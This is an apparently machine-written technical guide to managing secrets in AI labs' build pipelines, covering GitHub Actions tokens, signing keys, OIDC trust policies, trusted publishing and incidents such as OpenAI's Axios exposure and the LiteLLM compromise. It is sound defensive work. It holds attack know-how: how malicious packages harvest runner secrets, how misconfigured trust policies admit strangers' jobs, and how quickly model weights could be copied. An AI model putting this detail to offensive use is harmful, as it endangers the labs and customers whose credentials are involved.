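# Managing secrets in AI labs' build pipelines, third-party tools and contractor access

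## What a build pipeline is and why it holds secrets

A build pipeline is an automated system that turns changes in source code into software that people can run. When a programmer saves a change to the shared copy of the code, the pipeline tests it, then builds, signs and publishes the product, often without anyone typing a command. Engineers call this practice continuous integration and continuous delivery, or CI/CD. NIST, the US standards agency, listed the typical stages in its February 2024 guidance as build, test, package and deploy. Companies that ship apps also sign them so that a customer's computer can check where the software came from.

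Most of these stages touch something closed to the public, such as private code or a cloud account. A pipeline runs with no person present to log in, so it carries secrets, which are values that grant access to whoever holds them. Examples are passwords, access tokens, private signing keys and API keys (strings that identify a customer or program to an online service). The pipeline also runs a lot of code that its owner did not write, and any of that code may try to steal the secrets. OpenAI reported in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that a job for signing its macOS apps ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, while the job had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI thinks the certificate probably did not leak.

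### One code change, stage by stage

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab fixes a bug in the lab's command-line coding tool. The lab signs the tool for macOS and distributes it through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The tool's build pipeline runs on GitHub Actions, the build system of the code-hosting company GitHub.

The engineer sends the change, known as a commit, to the project's repository, which holds the code and its history. Even this step requires a secret, an SSH key or access token on the engineer's laptop that gives access to every repository the engineer may read or change. The commit's arrival triggers a workflow, which GitHub's introduction to the system describes as a file in the repository that lists what to run and when. Because this file is stored with the code, a person who can change one can often change the other.

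A workflow contains one or more jobs, each run on a machine called a runner. GitHub supplies a new virtual machine for each job, though companies with special hardware needs can use their own machines. All the steps of a job run on the same runner and can share data. Before the first step, GitHub creates a secret for that job alone, called the GITHUB_TOKEN or job token, which gives access to the repository containing the workflow. GitHub also fetches and decrypts the company's stored pipeline secrets and makes them available to the run, but a job can read a stored secret only if the workflow names it, as GitHub explains in *Secrets*.

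The job then downloads the tool's dependencies, the other software that the tool or its build needs. Each dependency may have dependencies of its own, so a project that lists a few dozen can easily install hundreds. They come from package registries, services that store and distribute packages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Public packages can be downloaded without a secret, but the lab's private packages require a read token, which gives access to unpublished code. The workflow also uses actions, which are reusable steps that, for instance, install a compiler or log in to a cloud provider. A third-party action is one that neither the lab nor GitHub wrote.

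Then the tests run. The job needs an API key to check that the coding tool can still call the lab's models. That key allows paid use of the models and anything else its account is permitted to do. Other tests may need a database password. Security scanners often run at this point too, each with a token for reporting its results.

Building the product usually requires only a credential for the storage where the team keeps base images and finished files. If that credential allows writing as well as reading, anyone who holds it can replace a file that a later job will trust.

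To sign the program, the job needs the private key for the lab's code-signing certificate. The certificate ties the key to the company's name, and anyone with the key can sign any program in that name. On macOS the job also needs credentials to submit the app for notarisation, Apple's automated check of software before release. The last stage is publishing, which requires an upload token for the registry. npm's *About access tokens* describes a build job with such a token as able to complete tasks "as you", meaning as the person who created the token. For a web service, the last stage would instead be deployment, and the job would need a cloud credential that can change the running system.

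### Why code in a job can take the job's secrets

An operating system normally gives a program the permissions of the account that started it. The steps of a job usually run under one account on one machine, so a test library, a vulnerability scanner and the lab's own build script all have the same access, including to keys that only one of them needs.

Pipelines usually deliver a secret as an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Any programs it launches inherit a copy by default. GitHub lets a workflow pass secrets to an action as environment variables or as inputs. GitLab, a competitor, also delivers stored variables to jobs as environment variables, and advises in *Pipeline security* that companies store only data they could tolerate exposing. A team can set a variable for a single step so that other steps do not inherit it. This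 helps against careless code but does less against hostile code. GitHub warns in *Compromised runners* that a determined attacker can harvest the job token and any secret the workflow mentions.

GitHub's *Secure use reference* gives a wider estimate, that one compromised action would have access to all the secrets configured on the repository, including, it seems, those the workflow never mentions. But GitHub also explains that its system clears unmentioned secrets from the runner's memory. The narrower account fits a single run, while the wider one applies if the attacker also gains write access to the repository, because anyone with that access can read all its secrets, for example by adding a workflow that names them. A defender who lists only the secrets in the current workflow file will miss the others that such an attacker could read.

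Malicious code in a package can run before the product uses the package. Packages can carry install scripts, small programs that run during the download stage, and GitHub (2026) reports a growing number of attacks that collect credentials at that point. Since version 12 of the npm client, which GitHub released in July 2026 and described in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, a dependency's install scripts run only if the project explicitly allows them. Malicious code elsewhere in the package can still run a few minutes later, when the tests load the package in the same job, often with the same secrets in place.

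GitHub and GitLab both hide known secrets in their build logs by printing a mask in place of the value. This guards against accidental exposure, but GitHub says it is "not a true security boundary", because code that can read a secret can alter it before printing it or send it over the network. GitLab also warns that malicious code can steal masked variables, as well as protected variables, which GitLab supplies only to pipelines on approved branches. In March 2026, GitHub acknowledged that its own runners could connect to any outside address. It has since begun a technical preview of a firewall that logs outgoing traffic, and it describes blocking as future work.

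Once someone has copied a secret out of the pipeline, the service it opens has little chance of detecting its misuse. A service authenticates each request by establishing who sent it, and authorises it by checking what that sender is allowed to do. Most secrets in a pipeline are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The service therefore treats a thief's request as the job's own and grants it the same permissions. Some services reduce this risk slightly. For example, npm lets a token's owner restrict it to chosen ranges of network addresses.

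### What an AI lab's pipelines open

An AI lab builds software much as other companies do, and a bank or a games studio would have most of the kinds of secrets described above. A few of these secrets give access to things that are specific to AI labs.

Labs now ship desktop apps, including chat apps, browsers and coding agents. These run on customers' machines, where they may read files and run commands. OpenAI says that a thief with its signing certificate could make malicious code look like OpenAI's own software. Notarisation limits the damage, because macOS by default blocks newly signed apps that lack it. But a build job that both signs and notarises apps holds the credentials for both, so one theft from it can defeat both checks.

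A leaked upload token for a developer kit can also put a lab's customers at risk. A developer kit is the library that customers install to call the lab's models, and they install it in their own pipelines and on their own servers, typically beside an API key. Anyone who holds the upload token can release a version that runs in all those places as customers update. GitHub says recent attacks spread this way, with attackers using credentials from one project to publish malware into others, where it collects more credentials.

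Labs also use services that few other companies need. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, stores and distributes trained models. A write token for it lets the holder replace model files under the lab's name, and a read token may give access to models the lab has not released. An experiment tracker, such as Weights & Biases, records the settings and results of training runs and sometimes stores copies of the model. A competitor with its API key could see which research ideas worked, though the key can look minor in a list of secrets because it can't be used to publish or deploy anything.

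Cloud roles control access to the most valuable assets. A role is a named set of permissions in a cloud account that a program can take on for a limited session. A job that tests training code may need a role that can read a sample of the training data, and a job that packages a model for release needs one that can read the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Teams often find it simpler to create one broad role and reuse it. If the role for a small test also covers the storage that holds the weights, a malicious library used in that test could reach them.

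### Reach and usable time

The harm a stolen credential can do depends on its reach and its usable time. Reach is everything the credential allows its holder to read, change or create. Usable time is how long a stolen copy keeps working. GitHub, npm and PyPI document both for their own tokens, which differ widely.

| Credential | Reach | Usable time if nobody notices the theft |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub job token | The repository that contains the workflow | Until the job ends: at most 6 hours on GitHub's runners, 24 on a company's own |
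| npm write token | Up to 50 chosen packages or groups of packages | At most 90 days |
| Ordinary PyPI upload token | One project or a whole account | No end |
| PyPI token from trusted publishing | The projects that trust that pipeline | 15 minutes |
| Code-signing certificate and key | Any program the thief chooses to sign | Until the certificate expires, often years |

Trusted publishing, in the fourth row, replaces a stored upload token with a temporary one that the registry issues after checking the job's identity. The npm limit is recent. Write tokens could last indefinitely until GitHub, which owns npm, capped their lifetime, a change it announced in *Strengthening npm security* (2025).

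A stolen credential works until it expires or its owner revokes it, whichever comes first. A long-lived credential has a distant expiry date or none, so its usable time depends on how long the owner takes to notice the theft and revoke it, which tends to be a long time. GitHub's figures, which Help Net Security reported in *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026), put manual revocation at around 40 days on average for secrets exposed in code, with roughly one in five taking more than 90 days. For that slowest fifth, a 90-day expiry limit would have ended the exposure sooner. These figures cover secrets that GitHub detected in repositories. Copying a secret from a running job may set off no alert, so revocation could take even longer.

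Credentials that do similar work vary just as widely in what they can access. For jobs that need a repository, GitHub recommends the job token first, then a deploy key, which gives access to a single repository, and then a token from a GitHub App, which an administrator can install on selected repositories. It tells users never to put a classic personal access token in a workflow. Such a token would give everyone who can change the workflow access to the owner's private projects and to every repository in the organisations the owner can access.

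A credential that can create other credentials can give access beyond its own expiry date. Until GitHub changed the rules in summer 2026, a thief with an npm token that bypassed two-factor authentication could create new tokens or add a maintainer to a package, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). The new maintainer account could keep working after the stolen token expired. From about January 2027, these tokens will also stop being able to publish directly, and a maintainer will have to approve each version uploaded with one.

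Short-lived credentials do little against an attacker who acts at once. GitHub notes that a thief can automate the use of a job token and finish in a fraction of a second, and publishing a malicious package takes only as long as the upload. An hour can be enough to steal a large model's weights. If a job's cloud credential lasts one hour and its runner has a connection of ten gigabits per second, an attacker could copy 4.5 terabytes before the credential expires. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes. Revoking the credential afterwards would not recover the copy, so denying the build role any read access to weights protects them far more than making its credentials expire quickly.

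## List the secrets each build job can reach

A team cannot limit a credential's scope or lifetime if it does not know that a job has it. So it first needs a list, for each job, of every secret the job's code could read, including secrets the job does not need. The list covers the whole job because each step can usually read secrets meant for the others.

For each secret, the team records its owner, what it gives access to, when it expires and which step uses it. The owner is the person who could replace the secret immediately without breaking something else. If nobody knows who that is, replacing the secret after a leak will probably be slow. If no step uses the secret, the job doesn't need it. Build jobs accumulate unused secrets, such as a token for a test service the team dropped two years ago, that are useful only to a thief.

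### Where to look

The list for each build job should include every stored secret named in the workflow file or in the actions that the file uses, because GitHub also keeps in memory any secret that an included action mentions. Some teams pack several credentials into one stored secret as a block of structured text, and each credential needs its own line in the list. The list should also show whether the company attached each secret to a repository, to the whole organisation or to an environment, which is a named target such as "production". According to GitHub, environment secrets allow an extra safeguard, because a company can require a reviewer's approval before a job gets them.

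The next step is to run the job and list the names (not the values) of its environment variables. The list often includes variables the file doesn't declare, since a step that logs in to a cloud provider may set temporary keys as variables for all later steps.

Files on the runner can also contain secrets, and they take longer to check. GitHub warns that if a workflow puts a secret directly into the text of a script, the runner saves the script to disk with the secret in it. Tools that log in to package or container registries often save the credentials in the home folder. GitHub's standard step for downloading a repository also leaves the job token on disk by default, so that later steps can use Git.

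Data stolen in a real attack suggests how many copies this produces. In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm packages and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, reports in its yearly *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that 59% of the 6,943 affected machines were build runners. About 30% held more than ten secrets, and 5% held over a hundred. Each secret that still worked appeared in roughly eight places on the same machine.

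Finding the secrets a job can reach takes a wider search on a company's own runners than on GitHub's, which are new for each job. GitHub can send jobs from several repositories to one company-owned machine, where a job may see a secret that another job passes on the command line. The list for a job on a shared machine has to include the secrets other jobs there can reach, plus anything administrators left behind, such as SSH keys.

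Cloud machines can also get credentials that no workflow file lists. Cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal address where a program can fetch details of its machine, including temporary keys for the role attached to that machine. Unless the team blocks the address, a test library can fetch those keys as easily as the team's own script. The keys expire, but the service issues new ones for as long as the machine runs, so the team should record the role and its permissions. AI labs have particular reason to check this because tests that need special chips are likely to run on the lab's own machines.

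The build platform adds its own credentials. The list should include the permissions GitHub's job token has in each job, because a workflow can raise or lower them. GitHub recommends read access to the repository's contents as the default. A job may also have permission to request an OIDC token, a signed statement of its identity that it can exchange for access to a cloud account or a package registry. The list should also include every service that accepts this exchange.

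If the job uses a GitHub App, the list should include both the App's private key and the token it produces. The token expires after an hour, but the key works until someone deletes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* reports that GitGuardian tested 4,802 App keys from public code and found that 474 still worked. Those keys belonged to 440 Apps, 98 of which could control workflows. One leaked key was for a tool that about 300 organisations had installed and given rights to change their code.

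Pipelines also keep caches, which are folders saved from one run to the next, mainly to avoid repeated downloads. A team that caches a whole home folder may save login files too, and a less trusted job may then load them. An attacker can also exploit shared files because, as GitHub points out, one job can write files that a later job will process. The list should therefore say which jobs can write to each cache.

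Old logs are also worth checking for secrets. GitHub masks secrets mainly by searching for exact matches, and it says the runner can mask only the secrets that the current job uses. A key that a tool has re-encoded or generated from another key may therefore appear in full. Such keys often leak through error messages, so it helps to run the job with invalid inputs and read the output.

The last places to check are outside the pipeline. A secret deleted from a file remains in earlier commits, and a fork (a copy of the repository under another account) includes that history. GitHub can keep serving a fork's commits after the owner deletes the fork. Chat and ticket systems need a search too. GitGuardian found that 28% of the incidents it recorded inside companies in 2025 involved secrets that appeared only in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence.

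### OpenAI's signing workflow

OpenAI's Axios incident is a worked example. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of the Axios library from its lead maintainer's account. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relays the maintainer's explanation. The attacker had posed as a company founder and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting, where the maintainer installed what looked like a missing update. It was a remote access trojan, which lets someone else run commands on the machine, and it gave the attacker the maintainer's npm login. Google has linked the campaign to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare*, an article from the news site Axios, which is unrelated to the library.

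The malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC and npm removed it about three hours later. During that time, a GitHub Actions workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran it. The workflow had access to a signing certificate and notarisation credentials for ChatGPT Desktop, the Codex app, the Codex command-line tool and the Atlas browser.

OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfigured workflow. The workflow referred to an action by a floating tag, a version label that the action's owner can move to different code at any time, instead of by an exact commit. It also set no minimum release age, a rule that makes a package manager ignore very recent versions. The malicious Axios version was at most about three hours old, so a minimum age of one day would have kept it out.

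OpenAI has not published the workflow. The table below applies the procedure to a similar job, which follows GitHub's guide to signing Apple apps and adds notarisation. The owners listed are examples.

| Secret | Where it sits | Step that uses it | Reach | Expiry | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing certificate and private key | Stored secret, then a file, then the Mac's keychain | Signing | Any program the holder signs in the company's name | Often years away | Release team |
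| Certificate password | Stored secret, then an environment variable | Importing the certificate | The certificate file | None | Release team |
| Notarisation key | Stored secret | Submitting the app to Apple | Any app the company's account can submit | None until someone revokes it | Release team |
| Job token | Added by GitHub | Downloading the code | The repository, within the permissions set | End of the job | Repository administrators |
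| Cloud role, if the runner is a cloud machine with one attached | Metadata service | Often none | Whatever the role allows | Keys renew while the machine runs | Infrastructure team |

The first row is a concern because a workflow that downloads code from the public internet can also reach a key that lasts for years and can sign anything. Signing a finished app requires nothing from npm. Four OpenAI products depended on that key, so when one copy might have been exposed, OpenAI had to issue new versions of all four. The same job also holds the key for Apple's notarisation check, listed in the third row, which adds to the problem.

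The second column shows an exposure that is easy to overlook. GitHub's sample workflow gives the certificate and its password to a single step as environment variables, but that step saves the decoded certificate as a file and imports it into a keychain, the Mac's store for passwords and keys. The import lets any program on the machine use the key without a warning, and the keychain is set to lock only after six hours, so every later step can sign. On a company's own Mac, the keychain may outlast the job, so the guide recommends a final step to delete it.

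OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably did not obtain the certificate, citing when the malicious code ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps, and other mitigating factors it did not describe. This fits what is known of the malware. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) describes code that ran automatically when npm installed the package and began by sending the attacker a listing of folders. If the certificate arrived in a later step, that first listing could not have included it.

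But the malware was built to keep running after the installation. Datadog Security Labs found that it contacted the attacker's server every 60 seconds for further commands. Bugs crippled the Linux and Windows versions, but Datadog reported no such bug in the Mac version, and companies normally sign Mac apps on Macs. An attacker who was watching could have looked again after the certificate arrived, if the job was still running. The order of the steps made theft less likely but did not rule it out, and OpenAI treated the certificate as compromised and replaced it.

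Six weeks after the Axios attack, OpenAI had a second incident involving the same kind of secret. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) says that malware from a different npm attack reached two employees' devices and took "limited credential material" from source code repositories the employees could open. Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows products. OpenAI found no misuse but had to replace its Mac certificate again. A list based only on the signing workflow would have shown the certificate once, in GitHub's encrypted store. The search of repositories and their history would also have found the copies that ordinary employee accounts could read.

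### Secrets leaked by AI companies

Two researchers at the cloud security company Wiz ran the search for old copies on the companies in the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of prominent private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, covers the full history of the companies' public code, along with forks, deleted forks, workflow logs and gists (short snippets shared on GitHub). It also covers the personal public repositories of employees and contributors, whom the researchers found through public membership lists, followers, account names and activity on sites such as npm.

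Wiz found verified secrets at 65% of the companies it analysed from a list of 50. It left out "the few" with no presence on GitHub and did not publish how many remained. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) and Wiz's own introduction both apply the percentage to the whole list. That can't be exact, because 65% of 50 is 32.5.

One leaked token for the model hub Hugging Face, in a deleted fork, gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company that Wiz did not have permission to name. Employees of the same company had also leaked keys for the experiment tracker Weights & Biases that exposed the training data for many private models. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, had leaked keys with permission to manage its organisation's account on its own monitoring service. Wiz says LangChain fixed the leak promptly.

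The 65% is a poor measure of severity, since a company with one minor key counts the same as the company with 1,000 exposed models. Wiz also sells security scanning, and it started from the hypothesis that any AI company with a big enough presence on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets". It did report a counterexample, a company with 60 public repositories where it found no leak. Another company had no public repositories but had still leaked a secret, which supports the decision to search employees' own accounts. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply.

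### How many leaked keys still work

The largest counts also come from companies that sell scanners. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were secrets for AI services, up 81%. They included 113,000 keys for the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and leaks of Weights & Biases keys more than doubled. GitGuardian added 105 detectors that year, many for AI services, so some of the growth may come from better detection. However, it also reprocessed its older data to keep the years comparable. Public commits rose by 43% over the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

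Such totals include strings that give no access. GitGuardian uses machine learning to remove false positives and reports a precision of about 99% or better in internal tests. Even at 99%, nearly 290,000 of the year's finds would not be secrets. Many of the real ones will have expired. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an academic analysis of how AI agents handle keys, warns that a vendor's count is not a census, and that finding a credential does not show it was live or that anyone exploited it.

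Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) separates live keys from dead ones by testing them. The company, which makes the TruffleHog scanner, searched a snapshot of 224 million public repositories that ended in August 2025. In July 2026 it tried the credentials against the services that had issued them, and 543,699 still worked. The snapshot held only the current version of each repository's main branch, so the search missed secrets found only in earlier versions or other branches. According to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*, the company also left more than three million Google keys untested because a key for a service like Google Maps is meant to be public.

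The working credentials had been exposed for a median of 784 days. The sample excluded keys that had already been revoked, so this median doesn't show how long companies typically take to revoke a leaked key. The same omission weakens Truffle Security's finding that leaks per file are increasing. It found 3.72 working credentials per million files last changed in 2014 and 11.62 per million for 2025, but owners had eleven more years to revoke the older ones.

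GitGuardian's retests are a better guide to how long a leaked key lasts because they follow the same group of secrets over time. Of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026, though GitGuardian's headline applies that figure to all secrets leaked in 2022. For secrets leaked in 2025, GitGuardian puts the share still valid at 77%.

The academic study *Keys on Doormats* (2026) examined a different source, 10 million popular websites, and found a much smaller number of valid keys, 1,748 for 14 services. After the researchers warned the owners, about half of the exposed credentials were gone within two weeks. That is encouraging compared with GitGuardian's figures, though removing a key from a web page does not by itself disable it.

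### What scanners and push protection miss

A secret scanner searches text for long random strings and known formats, such as the fixed prefix a provider gives its keys. Some scanners then test the key with its provider. GitHub's push protection uses similar checks when a developer uploads code and blocks the upload if it recognises a secret, though the developer can override the block. GitHub turned it on by default for public repositories in February 2024, and Truffle Security estimates that push protection has roughly halved the rate at which the kinds of credential it recognises reach public code.

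Push protection is limited mainly by which credentials it can recognise. Truffle Security found that 51.8% of the working credentials in its sample were of kinds that push protection lets through by default. Database connection strings, for example, get through because they have no provider's prefix. Google API keys have a recognisable format, but the keys for Gemini, Google's paid AI models, share it with the harmless Maps keys, so GitHub blocks neither. Private keys, which can include signing keys, also get through because GitHub classes them as a generic pattern that an organisation has to switch on.

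Ordinary passwords are even harder to find. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a command to a settings file when the user approves it with "don't ask again", including any password typed into the command. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reported that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files. Two widely used scanners missed most of the ordinary passwords, which look like any other word in a command.

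Testing whether a key works helps a team decide which one to replace first, but a scanner can't test a private key or an internal password without knowing what it opens. Apple signing keys are among the secrets that are hard to test. GitGuardian calculates that a team that acts only on confirmed keys would ignore 46% of the secrets that GitGuardian's own scoring system rates as critical. The company benefits from that conclusion, but the underlying problem is real.

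GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones, but GitHub's default push protection covers only public repositories. Within companies, only 4% of incidents involved a secret that appeared both in code and in chat or ticket systems, so scanning only code misses most of the secrets that staff share in those systems.

Scanners also don't flag secrets that are stored correctly. The malicious package ran in a workflow that had access to OpenAI's certificate. If the certificate was in GitHub's encrypted store before 31 March, as GitHub recommends, a scan of that workflow's code would have found nothing wrong.

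## Replace stored keys with short-lived credentials

For many services, a team can replace the stored key with a credential that expires, usually within an hour or so. The build job proves its identity to the service, which then issues the credential. GitHub added this option to its build system, GitHub Actions, in 2021, and engineers call it keyless authentication or OIDC federation. It has spread furthest on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which draws on data from the monitoring company's customers, found that 54% of organisations that connect GitHub Actions to AWS now use only this method, up from 37% in 2024.

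### How a job exchanges its identity for a credential

If the AI lab's coding tool has to copy each finished build to storage on AWS, an administrator first registers GitHub as an identity provider in the lab's AWS account, so that AWS can find GitHub's public signing keys. The administrator also creates a role that can write to that storage, with a trust policy that specifies which identities may use the role. GitHub and the AWS account never share a secret.

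Datadog's *No keys attached* (2023), a study of how these arrangements go wrong, describes what then happens each time the job runs:

1. GitHub gives the job an address and a request token, provided the workflow has permission to request identity tokens.
2. A login step uses them to request an OIDC token, and states the token's audience, meaning the service that will receive it.
3. GitHub returns a signed statement about the job, which expires in less than five minutes.
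4. The login step sends this statement to AWS with the name of the role it wants.
5. AWS checks the signature against GitHub's public keys and compares the statement with the role's trust policy.
6. If they match, AWS returns a temporary credential for the role.

On AWS, the credential lasts one hour by default. A job can request a lifetime as short as 15 minutes or as long as the role's maximum, which an administrator can set between one and 12 hours. Google Cloud's equivalent also lasts an hour by default. The procedure is much the same on Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secrets store, although each has its own format for the trust policy.

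The temporary credential is still a bearer token, and the role's permissions determine what it can access. The exchange only removes the stored key and shortens the time a stolen token can be used.

### Whom a trust policy admits

The facts in an OIDC token are called claims. The table compares four claims from an invented token, for a lab whose GitHub name is example-lab, with the conditions in two possible trust policies.

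| Claim | Value in the token | Narrow policy | Policy that is too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | GitHub Actions | GitHub Actions | GitHub Actions |
| Audience | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Subject | `repo:example-lab@1204/coding-tool@88317:ref:refs/heads/main` | Exactly this text | No condition |
| Workflow | Release build | No condition | No condition |

The subject combines the repository's owner, its name and the branch in one line, so the narrow policy admits only jobs from the main branch of the coding tool's repository. It still admits any workflow on that branch, including a nightly test that doesn't need access to the storage. To prevent this, a team can use a reusable workflow (a shared file that other workflows call) and have GitHub include that file's path in the subject.

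The broad policy admits every repository on GitHub. Its audience condition doesn't prevent this, because a job chooses the audience when it requests the token, although GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* describes the audience as a way to limit a role to one organisation. Anyone with a GitHub account can run a job in their own repository, request a token meant for AWS and take on the lab's role. They would need the role's full name, which includes the AWS account number, but these names are often public. Datadog found more than 500 of them, from over 275 AWS accounts, by searching workflow files.

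Careless wildcards cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenID Connect* gives the example of a condition that matches any owner whose name begins with the company's. An attacker can meet it by registering an organisation under the company's name with extra characters at the end. In the invented example, `repo:example-lab*` would admit a stranger's repository under "example-lab-tools".

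A wildcard after the repository's name admits every branch, tag and pull request in that repository. Datadog's sample policy from 2023 uses one. A wildcard may be acceptable for a role that reads test files, but it is too broad for a role that can read model weights, because an engineer who can push a new branch can change the workflow there and run it with the role's permissions.

The ID numbers in the example subject fix an older weakness. GitHub's subjects used to contain only names, so if an organisation gave up its name, somebody else could register it, recreate the repository and produce an identical subject. Subjects for repositories created after 15 July 2026 include permanent ID numbers for the owner and the repository. Older repositories keep the old format unless the owner opts in, renames them or transfers them. When a repository's format changes, its trust policies must change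 at the same time, or the cloud service will refuse the job's tokens.

When a job names an environment such as "production", the subject contains the environment's name instead of the branch. A policy that matches the environment is then only as strict as GitHub's settings for which branches and people may use that environment, so teams need to check those settings too.

A policy can also look narrow in the source code but allow broad access in practice. Datadog obtained credentials for a role belonging to the UK's Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website. The service's engineers used Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files, and had put the policy's subject and audience conditions in separate blocks with the same label. Terraform keeps only the last block when a label repeats, so the policy it created had no subject condition. The role could read and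 change copies of the service's repositories, some of them private.

The service fixed the policy within 26 hours of Datadog's report, found no sign of misuse in its logs, and removed the role's permission to read the copies. The episode is a good reason to inspect the policy AWS holds as well as the file that produced it. A more direct test is to run a job from an unrelated repository and confirm that AWS refuses it credentials. AWS also logs the subject of every successful exchange, so searching the logs for subjects outside the lab's organisation will find any role that a stranger has used.

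### How common the errors are

None of the scans for these errors gives a reliable rate. Datadog tested the 500 roles but reported only that it got into "a number" of them. Insomni'hack's *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments* (2024), a conference talk about the same kind of scan, gives a count of dozens. Dozens out of roughly 500 would be 5% or more, but the two counts may come from different samples.

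Other researchers found the same problem at about the same time. Rezonate's *From GitHub to Account Takeover* reports dozens of public repositories whose AWS or Google Cloud connections had such errors in April 2023. The dating-app company Tinder found several vulnerable organisations within hours of starting. Its *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* adds that some of the open roles belonged to AWS itself, which suggests the mistake was easy to make.

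In June 2025 AWS began to block the creation of roles whose policy lacks the subject check. Existing roles kept their old policies, so a lab that set up its pipelines before then should check each of its older roles. Companies on GitHub's enterprise plan can add a second barrier by giving their tokens a company-specific issuer address. A role that trusts only that address rejects everyone else's jobs even if its other conditions are wrong.

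### Publishing packages without an upload token

Trusted publishing, which issues PyPI's 15-minute upload tokens, uses the same exchange. A maintainer specifies which repository and workflow file may upload a package, and the registry checks the job's OIDC token against those settings. npm's equivalent was designed for uploads, so a job that installs the lab's private packages may still need a stored read token.

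PyPI's trust policy checks the repository, the workflow's file name and, if the maintainer chooses, an environment. It doesn't check the branch. If the maintainer leaves the environment blank, anyone who can push a branch with an altered copy of that workflow file can publish. The maintainer can prevent this by naming an environment that only the main branch may use.

LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway (software that passes requests to several AI providers), had malicious releases both before and after it adopted trusted publishing. In March 2026, a compromised security scanner ran in its pipeline, where the project kept its upload credentials as environment variables. The attackers used those credentials to publish two malicious versions on PyPI. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) named the static credentials as one of three causes and announced a move to trusted publishing.

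By October the project had switched to short-lived credentials, according to *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator. An attacker then got in through a key that had stayed live for 136 days, based on dates in The Vanguard USA, and obtained three developers' GitHub tokens. The attacker used one developer's token to switch off the repository's protections and change the release workflow so that it drew on a lookalike repository, then used another's to approve the release. The pipeline published malware to PyPI under its own trusted identity.

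Trusted publishing had left no upload token to steal. But security in October depended on who could change and approve the workflow, and a few stolen GitHub tokens were enough to do both.

### Signing without a stored key

With keyless signing, a method from the open-source project Sigstore, a build job uses a signing key for only a few minutes. The job creates a new key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate service along with an OIDC token. The service returns a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to the workflow's identity. The job signs the file, Sigstore records the signature in a public log, and the job discards the private key.

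Anyone who downloads the file can check that the signature matches, that the log entry was made during the certificate's ten-minute lifetime, and that the identity is the workflow they expected. The identity check is easy to skip, but without it a valid signature proves very little, because anyone with an account at a supported identity provider can get a Sigstore certificate.

npm and PyPI both use Sigstore for provenance attestations, which are signed records of the source and build system that produced a package. Like any signature, they vouch for where a file came from and not for what is in it. LiteLLM signed its container images by October, and its pipeline went on to sign the malicious ones.

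Keyless signing would not have helped OpenAI with the certificate in its Mac signing workflow. By default, macOS trusts downloaded apps only if the developer signed them with a certificate from Apple, not one from Sigstore. Labs therefore still need a long-lived signing key for desktop apps, and they have to protect it in some other way.

### Identities for training clusters and other services

GitHub issues identities only to its own jobs. Training runs on a lab's cluster and services that run for months also need to read data and save files. A team that has removed stored keys from its build pipeline may still be giving them to these programs. SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying programs wherever they run, and SPIRE is the software that most directly implements it.

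SPIRE consists of a central server and an agent on each machine. The agent first proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a signed document from the cloud provider. When a program on that machine asks for an identity, the agent looks up facts about it from the operating system or the cluster software, such as which user or container it runs under. It compares these with a list registered by the administrators. If it finds a match, the agent gives the program a certificate with a name such as "training/run-42". The program never has to present a secret of its own, so there is no initial secret to store.

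The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the agent replaces it before it expires, so a training job can run for weeks without a permanent key. SPIRE can also issue signed tokens much like GitHub's, which cloud services can accept through the same kind of trust policy. An attacker who copies a certificate from network traffic or a log can't reuse it as they could a bearer token, because a program using the certificate must prove that it holds the matching private key, which it never sends. Malicious code inside the program could still take both the certificate and the key.

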